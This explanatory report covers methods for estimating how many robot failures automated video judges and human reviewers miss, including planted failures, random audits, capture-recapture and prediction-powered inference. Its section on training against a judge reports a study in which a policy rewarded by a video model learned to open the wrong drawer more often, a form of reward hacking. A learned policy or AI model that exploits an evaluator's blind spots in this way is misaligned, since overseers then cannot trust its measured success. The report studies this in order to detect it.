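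One remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own account first. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) similarly had participants watch two robots attempt the same task and describe each attempt before choosing the better one, in a study that compared its automatic scores with human judgement. In a cascade, the reviewer could write down anything that looked wrong, then read the critique and watch again. This takes longer than starting with the critique, which can point straight to the relevant second. A reasonable compromise is to use the slower method for the random runs and mix in a few flagged ones, so that the reviewer can't guess which are which.

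Agreement between people is only modest reassurance. In *RoboLineage*, annotators agreed on the outcome of 97 per cent of the runs before they discussed them, and on the stage at which a run failed 91 per cent of the time. But they were applying the same task description, and two people can agree because both missed the same problem, such as a puddle. In the RobotArena ∞ study, the researchers deliberately chose pairs with a clear difference, so the results don't show how well people judge close cases.

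A person who reviews the same video as the judge is limited to the same camera angle. If a cube hovers below the level of the tray's rim, a person watching from the low front camera can't see the gap under it any better than the VLM could. Changing the angle makes some failures easier to detect and others harder. When Guan, Zhang and colleagues rendered the same final scenes from four directions, their judges wrongly accepted hovering cubes mostly from the oblique view, and cubes lying behind the goal mostly from the front.

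The reviewer should therefore get more evidence than the judge had. In a simulator, the reviewer can replay the run and move the camera freely. On a real robot, the extra evidence has to be recorded during the run, with a second camera, a microphone or a force log. For a small number of runs, someone can also inspect the table before anyone clears it.

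## How to measure what everyone missed

Someone who inspects the table before anyone clears it may find soup that the check, the judge and the reviewers all missed. The laboratory still won't know how many other failures went unnoticed, and it can't calculate recall without that number.

A benchmark can't measure a judge's recall for failures that the benchmark's writers never thought of. If a judge catches 90 of the 100 failures on the benchmark's list, its recall is known to be 90 per cent only for that list.

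Pooling results from several searchers doesn't show what all of them missed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of results from people and language models that had searched for relevant research papers. A paper could count as relevant only if at least one of four original searches had found it, so the study could not count papers that all four missed. Six of the 316 relevant papers appeared only in one human reviewer's results. Without that person, the total would have excluded those six, and everyone else's recall would have looked slightly better.

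Four procedures come closer to the true number, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold.

### Planting failures

A team can mix staged failures into the ordinary runs and count how many the judge reports. The people who stage them shouldn't have seen the check or the prompt, because they would tend to stage failures that it already covers. For example, a cook might have the robot cut salad on a board that has just held raw chicken, a failure that a robotics engineer might not think of.

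If the judge catches 28 of 40 planted failures, its estimated recall is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 55 to 82 per cent. The estimate applies to real failures only if they are as easy to spot as the planted ones. In the 8,000-run example, the judge found 96 of 160 hidden failures. If it caught 80 per cent of planted failures that were easier to spot, the team would estimate 96 / 0.8 = 120 hidden failures and conclude that the judge had missed 24, when it had missed 64.

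Planted failures can be too easy to detect because people exaggerate them or because the staging leaves a trace of the kind Navasardyan and colleagues describe. Staging some harmless runs in the same way is a partial safeguard. If the judge flags those too, it is probably reacting to the staging.

The team should also report recall separately for each kind of failure. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a test outside robotics, researchers planted errors in data taken from ten research sources and had a model review it. The model caught one of ten wrong dates and one of four random passages. It caught none of the 40 errors made by swapping rows or columns, and it cited page numbers in support of those wrong entries. A single average would have hidden that the model missed every swap.

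### Auditing passed runs at random

A random audit needs no list of failures. Suppose a person watches 300 randomly chosen passed runs and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all passed runs contains a failure, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

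If the team finds no failures in a sample of 300 passed runs, it can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of all passed runs contain one. For a sample of *n* runs with no failures, this upper bound is about 3/*n*. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and three would raise it to 2.6 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 runs with no failures, or 100 hours of viewing at two minutes each.

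Even a low failure rate among the runs a judge passed can mean that the judge missed a large share of the failures. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a similar audit of a collection of papers that evaluate language models. Of 9,379 randomly chosen records left out of the collection, 336 (3.6 per cent) belonged in it. Across all the omitted records, that came to about 4,761 missing papers, compared with 7,138 in the collection, which had therefore captured only about 60 per cent of the relevant papers. The audit used the project's own automated classifier, so it would also have missed papers that the classifier couldn't recognise.

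A robot audit has the same weakness if the reviewer misses failures. If the reviewer catches 70 per cent of them, the 1 per cent bound rises to about 1.4 per cent. The audit gives no bound on any kind of failure that the reviewer never recognises.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. When Guan, Zhang and colleagues tested their VLM on cubes hovering above a tray's rim, it accepted none of 160 images, but the images came from only 40 scenes. At 97.5 per cent confidence, 160 independent images would give an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the acceptance rate. The team counted scenes instead, which gave 8.8 per cent. A laboratory that runs a policy 30 times in each of ten kitchens has a similar problem, because the 30 runs in one kitchen may share a hazard.

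### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Webster and Kemp (2012) apply this method, called capture-recapture, to any search by two people.

Suppose two reviewers watch the same runs separately. One finds 30 failures, the other finds 24, and 12 failures are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40 per cent. If that reviewer finds 40 per cent of all failures, the 24 finds are 40 per cent of 60. In symbols, where *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are the two counts and *N*<sub>AB</sub> is the overlap:

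*N* ≈ *N*<sub>A</sub>*N*<sub>B</sub> / *N*<sub>AB</sub> = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different failures, so an estimated 18 remain.

The estimate of 18 is very uncertain because the counts are so small. For searchers who each stop after a set number of finds, Webster and Kemp's exact formula gives an average of 24.7 missed items with a standard deviation of 13.5. The average is somewhat lower for reviewers who search everything, but the uncertainty is still large.

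A more serious problem is the assumption that every failure is equally easy to find. If there were 40 more failures under the table, where no camera points, neither reviewer would find them. The counts would still be 30, 24 and 12, so the estimate would stay at 60 even though the true total was 100.

Blind spots don't have to be complete to do this. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> be the average chances that each reviewer finds a failure, and let Cov be the covariance between those chances across failures. With large counts:

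estimate / true total ≈ *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> / (*p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov)

A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. In the earlier example of shared difficulty, each judge finds 740 of 1,000 failures and both find 650, which gives an estimate of about 842 failures in total. Together the judges find 830, so only about 12 seem to be missing, but the true number is 170.

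The video judge and the force-and-sound check from the same example overlap on only 522 failures, because each is good at catching failures the other tends to miss. This makes the estimate 1,049, which is slightly too high. For a team deciding whether to release a robot, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

Public health researchers have the same difficulty when they estimate how many cases are missing from disease registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the doctors who code hospital diagnoses are often also responsible for notifying the other registers, so a case missing from one is likely to be missing from another. The review advises using at least three sources. A third source allows a statistical model to adjust for dependence between pairs. However, *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of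 the number of new HIV diagnoses* explains that researchers must still assume there is no further dependence among all three. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work saying that nobody can directly test whether the sources are independent or whether every case has an equal chance of being recorded.

Two reviewers of the same video should therefore treat 60 as a probable minimum. They also need to record each event they find, because two people can flag the same run for different reasons. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a method for teams that kept only the totals. It doesn't require knowing how many events both reviewers found, but its estimates should be less precise.

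### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts on every run with a person's labels for some of them. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a good run:

estimate = average of judge over all runs + average of (person − judge) over a random sample

In the 8,000-run example, the judge flags 880 runs, or 11 per cent. Suppose a person watches 400 of the runs at random, of which the judge flagged 44. The person confirms 5 of those flags, rejects 39 and finds 3 failures that the judge missed. The average correction is (3 − 39) / 400, or −9 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate is 11 − 9 = 2 per cent.

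The correction removes the judge's bias, but here the person's count alone gives a more precise estimate. The person found 8 failures in 400 runs, which is also 2 per cent. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the corrected one, because the judge's many false alarms make the correction noisy.

For rare failures, this method improves precision only if the judge is wrong about fewer runs than there are failures. In the example, the judge is wrong about 848 runs, and there are 160 failures. After grounding, it is wrong about 152 runs, which is roughly break-even.

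Badithela, Snyder and colleagues used the method to estimate how well policies perform on a real arm (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, 2025). In their system, SureSim, a simulator's score replaces the judge's verdict and a real trial replaces the person's label. They tested policies on real toy kitchen items and simulated copies of them, then added simulated runs with other objects.

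For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Using 60 paired evaluations and 700 extra simulated ones narrowed the average confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the team's measure of hardware trials saved, real trials alone would have needed over 25 per cent more effort to match that interval. The saving was over 20 per cent at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at −0.05.

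A related method, the control variate, gives the judge less weight when its flags correlate weakly with the human labels. In the 8,000-run example, ideal weighting would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 5 per cent with the judge's raw flags and by about a quarter with the grounded flags. But Badithela and colleagues found signs that the version they tested could give intervals that are too narrow.

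Both methods need a random sample, so a team can't use only the flagged runs that a person has already reviewed. They also treat the human label as the truth. If the reviewer also misses the soup, the difference between the person's label and the judge's is zero, and neither method corrects the error.

### When the policy improves

Even a good estimate may not hold for the next version of the policy. In the tray experiment by Guan, Zhang and colleagues, the VLM Qwen3.8-27B judged every run with the same prompt and low front camera, but it missed a larger share of the hovers after the controller improved.

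The team separates three quantities:

*m* = *b* × *c*

Here *b* is the share of runs that end in a hover, *c* is the share of those hovers that the judge accepts, and *m* is the share of all runs that end in an accepted hover.

- Untrained: 0.159 × 0.311 ≈ 0.050
- Trained: 0.0175 × 0.500 ≈ 0.009

The identity holds exactly within each of the 20 repetitions and approximately for their averages. Training cut *b* to about a ninth while *c* rose by a factor of 1.6, so *m* still fell by more than four fifths. The fall in *m* alone doesn't show that the judge was worse at detecting the remaining failures, nor does the rise in *c* alone show that the robot improved.

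The judge hadn't changed. It accepted most hovers below the tray's rim and few above it, for every version of the controller:

| Controller | Accepted below the rim | Accepted at or above the rim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 431 of 499 | 66 of 1,093 |
| Refitted on all its attempts | 640 of 795 | 81 of 969 |
| Trained on successes | 82 of 91 | 4 of 84 |

The mix of hovers changed. On average, 31.3 per cent of the untrained controller's hovers were below the rim, compared with 52.6 per cent of the trained controller's.

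A team that relied on the old miss rate of 31.1 per cent would badly underestimate how many of the trained controller's hovers the judge missed. The judge rejected 89 hovers, which at that rate would imply about 129 in total, 40 of them accepted. It actually accepted 86.

The team's own fixed test had not revealed this failure. In the main set of test images from this camera, the judge accepted all 51 successes and rejected all 32 hovers. But in an earlier experiment that used the judge's verdicts to select training data, hovers made up 81 per cent of the failures the judge accepted. The test included hovers only above the rim, not at the height where the judge failed. The later probe on either side of the rim confirmed this.

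### How refitting moved the miss rate

The controller was a script with adjustable settings, such as how high to hold the cube before letting go. In each round, the team ran 100 attempts, selected the successes and fitted new settings to them.

Refitting on all the attempts instead left the success rate almost unchanged, at 66.7 per cent, but raised *c* by 10.3 points, to 41.4 per cent. Selecting only successes added another 8.6 points, so more than half of the rise in *c* came from an update that barely changed the success rate.

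The fit itself may be part of the explanation. The original script chose heights evenly between 4 and 50 mm, while the fitted version used a log-normal distribution, which favours lower values. The team calculated that an ideal log-normal fit would raise the share of commands below 20 mm from 34.8 to 41.5 per cent before any selection.

Selecting successes for training could lower the hovers further because the script used the same height setting whether or not it released the cube. Successful low placements would lower that setting, and so lower the hovers, even though the training data contained no hovers. A few hovers would remain because the script kept at least a 2 per cent chance of not releasing the cube.

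A neural policy might not link the two in this way. The team's one pilot with such a policy produced only 3 hovers in 500 runs, too few to test the idea. The main experiment covered a single simulated setting and left only 4 to 15 hovers per repetition after training. The team also revised the experiment after seeing earlier results and reused some random seeds. The study shows that a miss rate can rise while a robot improves, but not how often this happens.

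### What the study reports about 2026 models

Guan, Zhang and colleagues also tested five commercial models from 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models judged only still images of fixed scenes, at low or minimal reasoning settings. They weren't tested on a policy as it improved, so nobody knows whether their miss rates would have risen too.

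The team asked each model whether the gripper was holding the cube and, separately, whether the robot had succeeded. A robot that is still holding the cube has failed. In the tray task, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less likely to give a success verdict when they reported a grasp. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, there was almost no correlation between the two answers. A model may therefore detect that the robot is still holding the cube without using that fact in its verdict, though these correlations don't show how it reasons.

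The team also used each judge's errors on the first set of scenes to predict which kinds of failure that judge would accept in new ones. The predictions met the team's criteria for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 but not for the other three judges. Even for those two, later analysis didn't show that the predictions were better than both of the simpler methods used for comparison.

### When the policy trains on the judge

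The judge did not influence training in the main tray experiment. When the judge's score is the training signal, the judge's mistakes can affect what a policy learns.

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with scores from a video model called Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 points, from 17.2 per cent. The share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer.

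Most of the untrained policy's failures achieved little and scored low. The average score over all runs was 0.32, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures. Training favours behaviour that scores higher than what it replaces, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common as clumsy failures became rarer.

The usual accuracy test missed Robometer's difficulty with wrong-drawer failures. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

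Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. A team runs the initial policy, labels the wrong-object failures and compares their average score with that of the competing runs. If the failures score higher, training will probably produce more of them. The prediction held in all nine studies, and the team had made seven of the nine predictions before training.

The check works only for a failure that someone has named. To look for others, a team could watch the initial policy's highest-scoring runs and check whether each one deserves its score. The judge that supplied the reward during training is a poor choice for the final evaluation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends independent judges, other sensors or a sample of human labels instead.

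### Other cameras and other words

A miss rate can change just as much when the policy stays the same. Guan, Zhang and colleagues photographed the same hovering cubes from four directions, and the same judge accepted very different numbers as successes:

| Camera | Accepted below the rim, of 160 | Accepted above the rim, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 |
| Level side | 16 | 0 |
| Low front | 148 | 0 |
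| Oblique | 160 | 85 |

The wording of an instruction also affects the score. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had models score real-robot recordings from 1 to 5 under several wordings of the same instruction, such as "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The table shows how often the same recording got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another.

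| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action reworded as goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 33% | 31% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

RoboReward-8B, a model trained to score robot videos, was the steadiest of these four. It may have had an advantage because its developers also made the benchmark that the recordings came from. Among the general models, neither larger size nor explicit reasoning reliably helped.

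These figures count any contradiction across a set of at least five wordings, so a single rewording flips the verdict less often than the figures might imply. For GPT-5.1, 4 to 10 per cent of rewordings flipped it, depending on the type. Jeung and colleagues didn't vary the wording of an open question about faults, but there is little reason to assume that open questions are unaffected.

### When to measure again

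A measured miss rate therefore belongs to one policy, one camera and one prompt, as well as one version of the judge. A team should measure it again after:

- retraining or refitting the policy, even if the success rate hasn't changed
- moving or replacing a camera
- rewording the judge's question or the robot's instructions
- switching to a new version of the judge
- giving the robot new objects, rooms or tasks

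A random audit of passed runs can put an upper bound on *m*, the share of runs with an undetected failure, and that bound gets lower as failures get rarer. It is a poor way to measure *c*, the share of failures that the judge misses, because a good policy rarely fails. For example, a random sample of 300 runs of the trained tray controller would contain only about five hovers.

To measure *c*, the team needs planted failures, including borderline ones such as cubes just above and just below the rim. Guan, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping such cases and reporting the success rate, *b*, *m* and *c* together, with the counts behind them.

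Old recordings are enough to test a new prompt or judge. Judging 300 videos would cost about $9 at the price Saurabh and colleagues measured. A new policy needs new runs, because the old recordings show only the old policy's failures.
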